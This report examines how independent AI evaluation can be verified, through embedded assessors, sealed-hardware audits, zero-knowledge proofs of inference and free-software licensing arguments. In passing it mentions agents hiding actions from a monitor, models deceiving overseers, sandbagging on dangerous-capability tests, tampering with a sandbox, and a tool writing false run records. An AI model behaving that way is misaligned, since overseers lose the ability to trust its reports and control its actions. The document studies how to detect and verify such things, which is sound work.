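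Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which is a sign of independence. But Goodfire's work will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and repair faults during training, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't set up to inform the public about their safety.

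Personal connections are difficult to avoid in such a small field. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR has since hired Greenblatt, its former contractor. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this rule doesn't cover friendships or hopes of a future job. Stricter rules would shrink a field already short of people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

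### What a reader who trusts neither side can check

A reader who suspects that OpenAI hides its failures and that the assessors are too close to the company can use the Hugging Face report to compare METR's and OpenAI's accounts of the same week. Agreement between them is modest evidence, because both draw on OpenAI's logs. Hugging Face can check the accounts better because it has its own record of what reached its servers. The reader can't check the count of 1,200 agents without OpenAI's logs, though a court might one day order the company to produce those logs, perhaps in the lawsuit that California filed in November.

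Outsiders can check even less about the monitoring pilot. The source code of Codex is public, so an outsider might be able to find the fix for the Codex flaw if it was in the published part of the program. But the monitor runs only inside OpenAI, so the public must rely on the company to learn whether agents can still hide hundreds of actions from it.

Apollo's reports should give sceptics more information even where evidence is missing, because Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess and may disclose refused attestations and the effect of redactions. A report that supports all four claims but mentions six refusals about internal use would deserve less confidence than one that mentions none. Readers can make this comparison only if Apollo reports refusals consistently, and OpenAI could avoid some refusals by not giving Apollo access to an employee.

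Readers can also compare one assessor's findings with another's. Apollo will ask whether training rewarded subversion, while METR looks for misaligned behaviour in the largest training run. If Apollo found no such incentive and METR found many cases of models deceiving their overseers in the same run, at least one of them would need to explain the discrepancy. The comparison would be more informative if both groups named the checkpoints and dates they examined, and doing so would reveal little about how the models work.

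None of this would expose records that OpenAI had altered before the assessors arrived. OpenAI could reduce that risk for future visits by publishing a daily hash of its run records. The assessors could then report whether the records they read matched the published hashes, even if OpenAI redacted everything else.

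## Tests run on sealed hardware or proved by cryptography

An embedded assessor learns a developer's secrets and promises to keep them, and readers have to trust the assessor's report. Some researchers want to replace part of that trust with tests in which neither the assessor nor the developer sees the other's secrets, and outsiders can check how the result was produced.

Suppose a government institute has written 500 questions about dangerous biology and wants to test a company's model with them. If it sends the questions through the company's API, the company can read them, and they may end up in training data. If it asks for the model's weights, the company will almost certainly refuse, because the weights are its most valuable property and a thief could misuse them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading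 model's weights to protect a benchmark.

A promise not to store the questions may not be enough, because leaks can be accidental. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models just by testing them.

### How a chip can vouch for a program

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory,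 so an engineer who removed the memory modules would find only scrambled data.

The chip also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, with a hash of each layer of software it has loaded. The institute in the example could build the test program from its public source code, hash it and compare the result with the attestation before sending any questions. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. Without one, the institute could tell that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.

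### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model and to let users check later that they are talking to the same model.

The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs the public key together with the hash of the image. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.

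The enclave decrypts and hashes both uploads, then runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code in either one can't interfere with the rest of the system. It publishes a single overall result in a public log, with a new attestation that contains the hashes of the enclave's software, the model, and the test code and data. According to the paper, the attestation also binds the result to these hashes, but the pseudocode leaves the result out of the signed data. A working version would have to include it, or someone could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

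The developer serves the model to users from another enclave, which retrieves the audit's attestation and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good safety score could show a regulator that statement, which is more direct evidence than statistical tests of a model's identity can provide.

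The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors instead of GPUs. The researchers therefore chose a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compressed its weights to four bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (chat messages, some of them attempts to get around safeguards).

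| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced speed by about a tenth on the same number of cores, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much. Most of the slowdown came from working without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, writing 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, takes nearly three hours. According to the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The introduction's figure of 21.7 times is for the four cores without an enclave.

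The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one. An enclave compresses the full model and signs a statement that the compressed model came from it. The statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and here their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because the compressed model also had a shorter context.

Sealed GPUs remove most of the slowdown. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an Nvidia H100 in its sealed mode and found it about 1% slower than normal. Cai and colleagues measured a performance loss of 2.9% when an H100 handled 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it handled only one.

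### Google's model and a private benchmark

Trask and colleagues believe their test is the first to use this technology to protect both one organisation's commercial model and another's private benchmark. An earlier trial, run in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic, used GPT-2, whose weights are public, and five rows of a biology dataset.

For the new test, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, part of the MLCommons safety benchmark AILuminate. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU, both in sealed mode. PySyft, a program from the privacy group OpenMined,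 coordinated the two sides.

The party that starts the enclave gains no special power except to switch the machine off. Both parties check the attestation and upload their models, questions and code. The enclave runs the code only after both parties have reviewed and approved it. They decide in advance who will receive the result.

The review is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. Under the proposed solution, each side can black out parts of its code, and the enclave checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would allow multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The other side can then see that the hidden code cannot send out its data.

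In the AILuminate test, staff at AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. They never received Gemini's weights. Google was not meant to see the questions or the answers, but the paper acknowledges gaps in this protection. Gemini relied on Google's own functions, which were too much work to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code that handled the questions. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

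AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The enclave made an accidental leak into training data much less likely, which was one of its main purposes. It gives less assurance that Google did not deliberately copy the questions, because Google supplied the model, the uninspected code, the computer and the service used to verify the computer.

The paper does not report scores, the number of prompts, the running time or the cost. It says that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing power. That may be true of a model that fits on one GPU, but the largest models need many, and the paper lists sealed clusters of machines as a next step.

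### Proving an answer without sealed hardware

Cryptography can also protect both sides' secrets without a sealed chip. In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator exchange encrypted messages and jointly calculate the model's answers. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B this way, each sample took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as in the enclave. The two computers exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes for 5,153 samples. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both follow the protocol.

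A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is that a model whose weights have a certain hash gave certain answers to certain questions, and the secret is the weights.

Running a model involves billions of additions and multiplications. In many proof systems, the developer records all the intermediate values and publishes a fingerprint of the record, so it can't change the record later. If only one step were false, a checker who looked at one step at random would almost never find it. The system therefore encodes the record so that one false step corrupts most of the encoded version. A few random checks will then almost certainly find the error, and random masking keeps the checks from revealing the weights.

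In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zkSNARKs, which are zero-knowledge proofs that are short and quick to check, to verify whole evaluations. The developer runs its model on a public dataset and makes a proof for each answer. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score. If a user later doubts that the developer is still using the same model, they can challenge it to prove that the same weights produced a particular answer.

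In 2024, cryptographic proof worked only for tiny models. A small image classifier with 19,800 parameters (individual weights) took 3.1 seconds per proof. A language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, and each token needed its own proof. A 100-token answer would have required about 77 hours of computing, although many machines could have shared the work. Checking each proof took less than three seconds.

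### How far proofs reach in 2026

The largest model in these demonstrations now has 1.6 million times as many parameters as before. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a free research prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

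An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Proofs remain slow without a GPU. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large with 16 tokens of text took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads.

FlashProve is fast enough for some benchmarks. In its main test, each proof covered one generated token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At the published speed, one GPU would take about 78 minutes to prove the answers to 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would total 9.4 gigabytes, and checking them would take less than two and a half hours.

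Longer answers are harder to check because the proof covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. FlashProve's version also always chooses the most likely token. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. An honest company could therefore fail the strict check unless it served the whole-number version to its customers. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in Claude.

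Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, measured how much that switch would reduce quality. His system proves complete replies, including the random choice of tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable model, took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. The whole-number version's top choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two related models, whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, so the effect on multiple-choice tests may be small.

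*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, instead proposes checking random samples of the calculations a normal service performs. This would let companies keep their existing software, but at the default settings the checks could miss a company that skipped almost half of the computation. Song has produced a proof covering a full reply only for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the proof took about 100 times as long as generating the reply.

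The table compares the main methods. The slowdowns have different baselines, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Keeps weights from the evaluator | Keeps questions from the developer | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed GPU | Yes | Yes | About 1% to 15% |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | About 230 times |
| FlashProve | Yes | No | About 72 to 94 times |
| Sable | No, after about 20,000 proofs | No | 41 to 50 times |

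FlashProve and Sable keep the model secret from the evaluator, but they don't keep the test questions secret from the developer, who must run the model on them to make the proof. These systems suit public benchmarks, or private ones that the evaluator is willing to retire after a single use. For questions that must stay secret, sealed GPUs are the only method in the table fast enough for routine use.

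### What a genuine certificate leaves open

When it works, an attestation or proof shows that particular code ran a particular model on particular data and produced a particular result. For the 98% refusal rate in the first section, it could show that the model with a given hash refused 980 of the 1,000 requests, according to a given grader. If the developer later replaced the grader, as Jigsaw could with Perspective API, the hash would change.

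The certificate does not show that the test is any good. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave would have certified scores on SWE-bench Verified even though about 16% of its problems had serious faults. Sealing may make such faults harder to find, because fewer people see the questions. In Attestable Audits, the enclave releases only the overall result, so outsiders can't examine the 20 requests that got through or apply their own scoring rule. Evaluators can avoid this by arranging to receive the answers, as AVERI did.

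A hash also identifies code without showing that it is correct. In the experiment on run records, attestation would have exposed the version of aider that wrote false entries, because its hash would have differed from the published program's. It would not have exposed the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records, because SWE-agent's published code omitted them. A hash does not show that a proof-checking program is correct either. FlashProve's designers used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that their protocol is sound, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

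A developer can also choose which models to submit. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best one. With an enclave, the evaluator has to approve every run, so it could at least report the number of runs. Detecting a model trained to do badly on tests of dangerous skills is much harder. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They suggest that special chips might verify that no such training took place, but say that doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would also be very difficult.

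The tested system may differ from the one the public uses. An attested test of the weights alone would leave out the kind of content filter that produced Anthropic's refusals in RefusalBench. The developer could also load the filter and system prompt into the enclave so that the hashes cover them, but the certificate would no longer match the service once the developer retrained the filter. Song's design includes hidden prompts, but its first version leaves out separate classifiers and compaction.

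The test of Gemini had no serving step like the one in Attestable Audits, so it gives today's Gemini users no way to confirm that they are getting the tested model. To offer that check, Google would have to serve its customers from sealed hardware. Song notes that the existing technology depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

### When the seal fails

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around sealed hardware. Schnabl and colleagues list three types of attack. In a side-channel attack, someone infers secrets from outward signs, such as patterns in the encrypted memory. In the second type, the machine's operator interrupts the sealed program at harmful moments. In the third, the operator gives the processor false information about where its data is stored. The operator is often in the best position to attempt these attacks, and in a test of a commercial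 model, the operator may be the developer.

Chip makers issue fixes for many of these flaws. Because an attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, an evaluator can refuse to use a machine that lacks the fix. A fix doesn't help with questions that have already leaked, and it leaves doubts about results signed before anyone knew of the flaw.

Everyone involved also has to trust the chip maker. If its signing keys leaked, whoever had them could sign a statement about a test that never took place. The maker also keeps the lowest layers of software on the chip closed, so outsiders can't inspect them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't use them to target one evaluator.

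Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from different makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, since breaking one enclave would reveal the model and the questions. Repetition therefore best suits tests with public questions and a downloadable model, where a leak would do no harm.

### Agents that need tools and a network

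The sealed tests described so far put questions to a model and collected text. An agent also has to run programs and often needs the internet, but the enclave protects secrets by restricting what leaves it. If an agent types part of a secret question into a search engine, the search company receives that text. The attestation also doesn't cover the websites the agent visits, so the same model and code could get a different score a week later if a page changed. Cryptographic proofs have a similar limit, since Song's design can record an outside tool's output but does not establish that the output is true.

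Coding tests are easier to seal, because the evaluator can put the project, its tests and the harness inside the enclave and leave the network off. The evaluator could also include copies of tools an agent might otherwise download. UK AISI left internet access on in July 2026 partly so that agents could download such tools, and supplying them inside a sealed test would have kept its agents away from real organisations. The set of tools would have to be large, though, or the test would underestimate what an attacker with full internet access could do.

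Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop automatically if a model tampered with its own harness or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. But they also say that the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, so detecting a later change would require measuring the software again during the run.

Sealing also makes an agent harder to supervise, since staff outside can see that data is leaving the machine but not which commands the agent is running. The enclave could encrypt the full run record for the evaluator and sign the record's hash together with the score. An investigator who later obtained the record could confirm that it came from that run. The developer would have to agree to this, and might refuse if the record included the model's raw reasoning.

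## The free software argument about computing on someone else's server

Sealed hardware can show outsiders which program produced a score, but the program still runs on a machine that someone else controls. The free software movement, which Richard Stallman began in 1983, objects to that control itself. Its argument supports some demands for opening up AI systems much more strongly than others.

### The four freedoms

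"Free" here refers to liberty, not price. Stallman's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* lists four freedoms, numbered from zero, that a program's users should have. The last column of the table applies them to an evaluation harness.

| Freedom | What users may do | Use to an outsider checking a score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run the program for any purpose | Rerun the test |
| 1 | Study and change the source code, the form in which programmers write it | Find a fault in the scoring rule and correct it |
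| 2 | Pass on exact copies | Send the harness to a second laboratory |
| 3 | Pass on changed copies | Publish the corrected version |

If any of the four freedoms is missing, the program is "nonfree", or proprietary. The freedoms belong to people who receive a copy, so anyone who distributes a program should give the recipients all four, but nobody has to distribute one. In Stallman's view, someone who writes a program and uses it privately does no wrong to others.

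### Stallman's argument step by step

In *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, Stallman counts a computing job as a person's own if they could do all of it without contacting anyone else's computer, given free copies of the necessary programs, all the data, and computers as powerful as necessary. Translating a text meets this definition, but buying something from a shop does not, because the shop has to take part however powerful the customer's computer is.

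His second premise is that people deserve control over their own computing. He bases this on freedom, which he defines as control over one's own life, including the programs one uses in it. The premise doesn't depend on harm, so even a service that treated its users perfectly would be taking that control from them.

The third premise is that a service denies users this control. Buyers of an ordinary proprietary program usually get a file their computer can run, even if they can't easily study or change it, but users of a service don't get a copy at all. They also have to send the operator their data, which has the same effect as spyware. The operator can change the software at any time without asking them, as Jigsaw did with Perspective API.

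Stallman uses the term Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS) for using someone else's server in place of one's own copy of a program. He concludes that SaaSS is always unjust to the user, and he recommends refusing such services and running free programs instead. He considers a rented server acceptable if the renter decides what software it runs.

Sealed hardware weakens part of the third premise. Stallman writes that users of a service cannot find out what it really does, but with an attestation they could check which code the server had loaded. They still couldn't change that code or keep using it after the operator switched it off. His conclusion therefore still holds for anyone who accepts the second premise, though an attestation might be enough for a researcher who only wants to know that a score is genuine.

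### Why a service is neither free nor nonfree

Stallman argues in *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues* that the word "free" doesn't apply to a service, because a program exists in copies and a service is an activity. He compares a program to a recipe, which a person can own a copy of, and a service to a cook's way of working, which a person can't. On this view, calling a hosted classifier "free" is a mistake, because its users have no copy to which the four freedoms could apply.

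Putting free software on the server doesn't solve the users' problem either, because the operator has the copy and so gains the freedom. If the operator wrote the program and never distributed it, Stallman calls it free in a trivial sense, since its only user has all four freedoms. By that reasoning, a safety classifier that a company wrote and never released is already free software for the company.

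Releasing the server's code still helps the public, because people with the skills can set up their own servers. But in an August 2026 interview with FOSS Force, a news site about free and open-source software, Stallman said that a person who uses a hosted language model can't modify the copy that answers them, "even if it is a copy of a free program".

### The test applied to four AI systems

Stallman's essays do not discuss AI evaluation. The results below are an analysis based on his test, not his own verdicts.

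| Activity | Could the person do it alone, given the programs, data and hardware? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher scores their own texts with a hosted classifier | Yes | SaaSS |
| A company tests its own model on someone else's hosted harness | Yes, unless it needs an independent result | Usually SaaSS |
| A developer filters the traffic to its model | The developer and its customers both have to take part | Not SaaSS, though the model behind the filter usually is |
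| A developer logs its own training runs | Yes, and it already does | Not SaaSS |

The argument is strongest for a researcher who uses a hosted classifier, who is in the same position as someone using a translation service. Researchers who used Perspective API had the texts and lacked only the model. A group can also lose control of its computing this way. Stallman's example is an organisation that relies on Google to search its own web pages, and HELM's organisers relied on Jigsaw to score answers they had already collected. Stallman is even stricter with public agencies, which he says have a duty to keep full control of the computing they do for the people. A government institute that graded its safety tests with a company's hosted classifier would breach that duty.

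Stallman describes an exception for software testing that fits a hosted AI harness poorly. He writes that a site which runs tests for a software project isn't providing SaaSS if the tests consist of running the project's own programs, because the project controls "the crucial software being run". A company could argue that its model is the crucial software in a benchmark, and that would be convincing if the harness only started the model and reported whether it crashed. But an AI harness also determines what the model remembers and how it is scored, so whoever controls the harness controls much of the result. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, differed by 37 points between harnesses.

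The argument is weaker when a company wants a score that others will believe. ARC Prize's hidden games are useful because the companies don't have them. If a company had the games and ran the test alone, its score would not be independent, so ARC Prize is part of the activity in the same way that a shop is part of a purchase.

The argument applies differently to a hosted model and to the filter that guards it. A customer who asks a hosted model to debug a program is doing their own computing, so the model is SaaSS for them. The filter decides which requests the company will serve, and that decision inherently involves the company. A customer with their own copy of the model wouldn't need the company's filter. The argument therefore supports asking for a copy of the model, or refusing to use it, but gives little support to a demand to inspect the filter while the model stays hosted. Stallman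 also recognises other ways a service can wrong its users, such as misleading them. Anthropic's plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling the user would be an example.

The argument doesn't apply to the training log. The developer is doing its own computing on its own machines, as Stallman wants people to be able to do, and keeping a private program private wrongs nobody. Outsiders who want to read the log can instead argue that the developer bases public safety claims on these records, or that its agents can harm people who never agreed to deal with it, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. These are arguments for accountability, and they justify letting an independent party inspect the log but not giving everyone a copy.

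The argument is also not a reason for outsiders to stop testing hosted models. A researcher who sends 1,000 harmful requests to a service to check its refusal rate is studying that service, and no program on the researcher's own computer could replace it.

### What section 13 of the AGPL requires

The movement's main legal tool is the copyleft licence, which lets anyone use and change a program on condition that the versions they pass on stay free. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). It requires people to provide source code only when they give out a copy, so a company can modify a GPL program and run it on a server without showing anyone the changes. Programmers called this the "ASP loophole". According to *GPLv3 and Software as a Service* (Smith, 2007), a draft of the GPL's third version would have let authors add a requirement that closed it. The final version left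 that option out, and a separate licence now closes the loophole.

That licence is the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL. Section 13 applies to anyone who modifies the program, which the licence defines as copying or adapting it in a way that needs copyright permission, other than making an exact copy. The modified version must "prominently offer all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network" a chance to get its source code from a network server, free of charge, by standard or customary means.

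The licence calls what they receive the Corresponding Source. It includes all the source code needed to build, install, run and modify the program, along with the scripts that control those steps. It leaves out standard system libraries and general-purpose tools that the operator uses unchanged.

The licence gives everyone unlimited permission to run the unmodified program, so an operator who has not modified it has no duty to its users under section 13. The GNU Project's explanation was unclear about this until Stallman's change note *www/licenses why-affero-gpl.html* (2015) corrected it. An operator who has modified the program owes the duty only to people who use it over a network. Someone who reads a benchmark score in a launch post has not used the harness that produced it, and neither has a customer of the model it tested.

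### A modified harness under two licences

Suppose a university laboratory publishes an evaluation harness. An AI developer changes the grader so that it counts an answer that hedges and then helps as a refusal. The developer hosts the modified harness, and customers use it to test models they have trained further. One customer's model gets a refusal rate of 95%. That looks too high to her, so she wants to see the grader.

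If the laboratory used the MIT licence, the customer can't demand the developer's modified source code. The licence lets people do almost anything with the code as long as the copies they pass on keep the copyright and licence notice, and the developer has passed on no copies. The Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero GPL version 3 and the “ASP loophole”* explains that using a web service is not a "distribution" of the software behind it. The customer can download and run the laboratory's original harness, but it doesn't contain the changed rule.

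If the laboratory released the harness under the AGPL, the developer has to offer the customer the complete source of its modified version, because she uses that version over a network. She can find the new rule, run the harness on her own computer with the new rule and then the old one, and compare the refusal rates. She can also publish both versions so that other customers can do the same.

If the developer refused, she would depend on the laboratory, which holds the copyright. A breach ends the developer's licence, but a first-time offender gets it back permanently by complying within 30 days of a notice from the laboratory. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* says the licence is meant to let the original author, here the laboratory, see and reuse other people's improvements. It also says that the AGPL does not address SaaSS, and Stallman's 2015 note adds that no software licence could.

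Neither licence would give the customer any of the following:

- **The hidden test questions.** If the harness loads them from a separate file, they are data that the program works on, not part of its source code. A developer who wrote them into the code itself would have a harder time withholding them.
- **The logs.** The AGPL covers a program's output only if the output itself contains enough of the program to count as a copy or adaptation. A record of what a model answered normally wouldn't.
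- **Proof of what is running.** The developer could offer one version of the source and run another. An attestation from sealed hardware could expose this only with a reproducible build, which the AGPL doesn't require.
- **Anything at all from a sole copyright holder.** A company that wrote the whole harness can publish it under the AGPL and host a different version without offering the changes. As a participant in the mailing-list thread *You need to pay to access AGPL3 scripts?* observes, no licence can limit what the owner does with their own work.

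The exception for sole owners shrinks when a company accepts code from outsiders who keep their copyright, because the company then needs their permission too. It can avoid this by asking contributors to sign over their rights.

The AGPL could hinder a confidential audit. It forbids adding restrictions when passing on a copy, so the developer could not give an outside assessor its modified harness on condition that they keep it secret. The exception for contractors covers only people who work exclusively on the developer's behalf and under its direction, and an independent assessor should not work that way. Assessors who use the harness on the developer's own machines, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's monitor, never receive a copy, so the problem wouldn't arise.

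### The Franklin Street Statement

Some people in the movement don't think that users should simply refuse hosted services. On 16 March 2008 a group met at the Free Software Foundation, the non-profit that Stallman founded in 1985, to discuss how such services affect users' freedom. The meeting, organised by Benjamin Mako Hill and Henri Poole, led to the *Franklin Street Statement on Freedom and Network Services* (2008). That July, Lee (2008) announced the group's website in *autonomo.us activist group to focus on freedom in network services*.

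*Franklin Street Statement on Freedom and Network Services*, by Hill, reproduces the opening text, which acknowledges that services can be easier to set up than local software and better for collaborating and combining data. It also warns that centralisation has "powerful effects on software freedom and user autonomy". The group also considered how the people who build services can help or harm users. That question allows for duties on operators that a simple rule of refusal doesn't address, such as announcing when a model changes.

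The two positions later moved closer. Hill (2009), in *MakoHill (LP09)*, suggested improving the statement by distinguishing network services that do their users' computing for them from those, such as Wikipedia, that don't. He thought people who want freedom should reject the first kind. Stallman says that the statement "made a stab" at these issues and that nobody fully understands them yet. But mlncn (2020), in *Explain why GNU's dogmatic dismissal of any software as a service*, thinks it is misguided to reject even hosted services that run free software. Users of such a service can at least move to another host with the same code, which users of Perspective API could not do.

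### Weights and training data

The weights of a language model or classifier determine most of what it does, so having the program's code is not enough. Stallman (2023) tentatively concluded that weights ought to have a free licence, whether they are "just data" or something like a program, because they help control the system's behaviour. People disagree much more about training data.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. According to InfoQ (2024), the definition requires the code, the parameters (mostly weights), and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. BigDATAwire (2024) reports that it does not require open data. The Free Software Foundation wants more than the definition requires.

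| Question | Open Source Initiative | Free Software Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Must the weights be available? | Yes, on terms it approves | Yes, under a free licence |
| Must the training data be available? | Only what the developer can lawfully share, with details of the rest | Yes, all of it |
| Can a model trained on private medical records qualify? | Yes | No, though using it may be excusable |
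| Is the definition final? | Version 1.0, since October 2024 | No, still in progress in May 2026 |

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons for not requiring developers to release all their training data. Programmers who want to change a trained model do not necessarily start from its training data. Requiring all the data would also confine open-source AI to a small niche, because the law often allows developers to train on data but not to pass it on. A detailed description is enough for data that cannot be shared, and a hospital could use it to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. In the initiative's trial of its definition, volunteers passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components or incompatible legal terms.

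Kooyman and Siewicz disagree in their 2025 talk, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*. They hold that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch, not just train it further. They agree with the initiative that weights have no source code in the usual sense, but they put the ability to study and modify a system first. In 2024 the foundation had already said that an application trained on data such as medical records would be nonfree, but that using it "could be ethically excusable" for a job vital to society (quoted in FOSS Force, 2025).

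The difference could matter, for example, to an outsider looking for the cause of Perspective API's odd German scores. To meet either standard, Jigsaw would have had to release the weights. The foundation's standard would also have required the training data, including comments that Jigsaw may have had no right to share. Under the initiative's definition, Jigsaw could have withheld those comments but would have had to describe how it had collected and labelled them, which might have been enough to narrow down the cause.

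The disagreement could also change what the AGPL requires. The licence defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". If a company retrained an AGPL classifier and hosted it, users could ask for the new weights under one reading, and for both the weights and the new training data under the other. In a 2025 debate among the developers of Debian, a free operating system, Stoutner's *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* counted training data among the preferred forms, and would have put applications that lack it in Debian's section for nonfree software. The resolution was withdrawn that May, which left the question open. The AGPL also works through copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights at all. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on that.

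The foundation has nevertheless made its demands more specific. In March 2026, according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), it urged Anthropic and others who train on large internet datasets to release their models, training configurations and code. It added that if it went to court over its own copyrighted works, it would ask for users' freedom as part of any settlement. Stallman said in August that he had heard of one language model that seems to meet the full standard, including the release of training inputs, but had not yet seen this confirmed.

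Both definitions apply only to released systems. The only consequence for a company that keeps its models on its own servers is that it does not qualify for the label.

### Objections and the movement's replies

Many people can't afford the hardware. Radchenko (2023), a free software developer, pointed out to Stallman that some language models need more than 64 gigabytes of memory. Stallman agreed that there may be no practical way to run some models except on a server, but replied that this "does not alter the injustice of SaaSS". His reply is consistent with his test, which assumes the user has the hardware, but it doesn't offer an alternative to users who don't. They can rent a server to run a downloadable classifier or a model such as gpt-oss-20b, but not GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't give out copies.

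Radchenko also wondered whether ChatGPT is SaaSS. OpenAI can train on users' conversations, so using it might resemble editing Wikipedia, where contributors do the project's computing rather than their own. The comparison seems weak because people edit Wikipedia to change Wikipedia, while someone who asks ChatGPT to summarise a letter wants the summary, and could get it without OpenAI if they had a copy of the model.

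Others prefer a service because it is easier. Stallman answers that the reason makes no difference, and that people who come to depend on a service find it hard to leave when the operator raises the price. He accepts that the free software movement can't stop people from choosing such services, and proposes to explain the dangers and set an example by refusing to use them. The closure of Perspective API has put its users in a similar position, which supports his warning. It gives less support to his remedy, because if researchers had refused the API in 2017, many would have had no comparable tool, and some of the studies that exposed its faults would not exist.

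Under Stallman's principles, an organisation that writes benchmark questions and shows them to nobody does no wrong, just as with a private program. Sharing the questions with a few people in confidence is harder to reconcile with those principles. Stallman thinks it wrong to promise not to share a program, and he extends the four freedoms to other practical works, such as textbooks and reference books. If test questions count as practical works, his principles allow complete secrecy or full release, but not the confidential review by independent mathematicians that might have caught FrontierMath's errors earlier.

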